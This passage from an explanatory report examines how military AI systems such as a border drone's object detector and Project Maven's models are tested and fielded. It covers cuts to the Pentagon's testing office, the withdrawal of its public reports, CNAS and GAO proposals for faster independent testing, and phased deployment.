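The reorganisation also removed the directorate for emerging technologies. Its acting head had sponsored research on how to test AI, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Others can continue that work, but the office has lost a group whose job was to prepare for systems like the drone's detector.

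GAO's evidence concerns risk, and Defense News points out that it includes no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because finding such cases is part of the central office's job. The border drone might be little affected, since a service's own test agency would run its operational test and the central office would probably never have overseen so small a programme.

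The public also lost information in 2026, when the office withdrew its annual reports from its public website. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible because the reports describe faults in current equipment. But in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress reply that the reports were unclassified and that the law requires a version without restrictions on public access. Outside buyers learned about the Blackjack's blocked camera and the Triton's untested configurations from the office's public reports, and a small border force has few other ways to learn from American tests.

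### What rapid updating achieved in Ukraine

Supporters of early fielding often point to Ukraine, where drone developers work with data from the ongoing war. Little public evidence exists about detectors there, and the defence ministry's 70 percent detection rate is hard to interpret. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) describes the autonomy reportedly guiding drones in Ukraine as basic.

The best-documented case of fielding first and testing in use is the retraining of Project Maven's American models after they failed in snow in 2022. Some of the retraining took only a night, and no ordinary test cycle would have delivered new models that quickly.

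But full recovery took longer, and many false detections remained. The original failure was also avoidable, because a test on snow in Alaska before the war could have revealed the fault that rapid updating later repaired.

The fault was also unusually easy to notice. The column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv was large and widely reported, so analysts knew what the models should have found. Front-line drone crews sometimes get similar confirmation, such as when they fly closer to a suspected vehicle and find a wreck. But a border force rarely learns about someone who crossed unseen. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that developers can fix known faults quickly, but weak evidence that users will notice when the AI misses someone.

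### Faster tests by independent testers

Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, sees a danger in fielding AI as fast as possible to keep up with China. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that troops would discover in battle that systems didn't work as intended, while the enemy tried to counter them.

The CNAS report proposes ways to make testing itself faster. It recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI that is hard to assure, so that testers don't discover "hidden AI" late. Operators would work with developers early, when faults are cheapest to fix. Programme offices would keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators. The department would also supply validated simulation tools, so that each programme need not build its own.

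CNAS also wants test ranges to revise their safety policies, because a failed test of an uncrewed aircraft doesn't endanger a pilot. The change could speed up the border drone's flights, but the range would still have to protect the people walking underneath.

None of these proposals lets a company evaluate its own system. Involving testers early does put their independence at some risk, since testers who have spent a year improving a detector may be reluctant to fail it. To reduce this risk, the force can have one team advise the developer while another holds the independent test set and scores the final trial.

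GAO's 2025 recommendations are similar. They include involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, collecting users' views throughout and using digital twins, which are computer models updated to match the real system. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. It had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

Congress is considering other measures. A proposal from the House Armed Services Committee would create regional test hubs and a central record of test sites, which could shorten the wait for a range. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write testing requirements for military AI into law, so the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive them. The bill would also create a central repository of incidents, which a unit that found a detector failing in snow could use to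 warn others that used it.

A border force could start using the drone in some conditions while still testing it for others, rather than choosing between a year of testing and immediate full use. It could field the drone in summer on its busiest sector, where the drone has already passed its tests and collecting 20 verified crossings takes four nights. Some guards would keep watching the raw video. When snow came, the drone would fly in shadow mode while walkers crossed the pass. On a quiet sector, the force should do more of its testing first, because ordinary use provides evidence too slowly. An army that wants warning of an invasion would learn even less from use, because the first real example might be the invasion itself.
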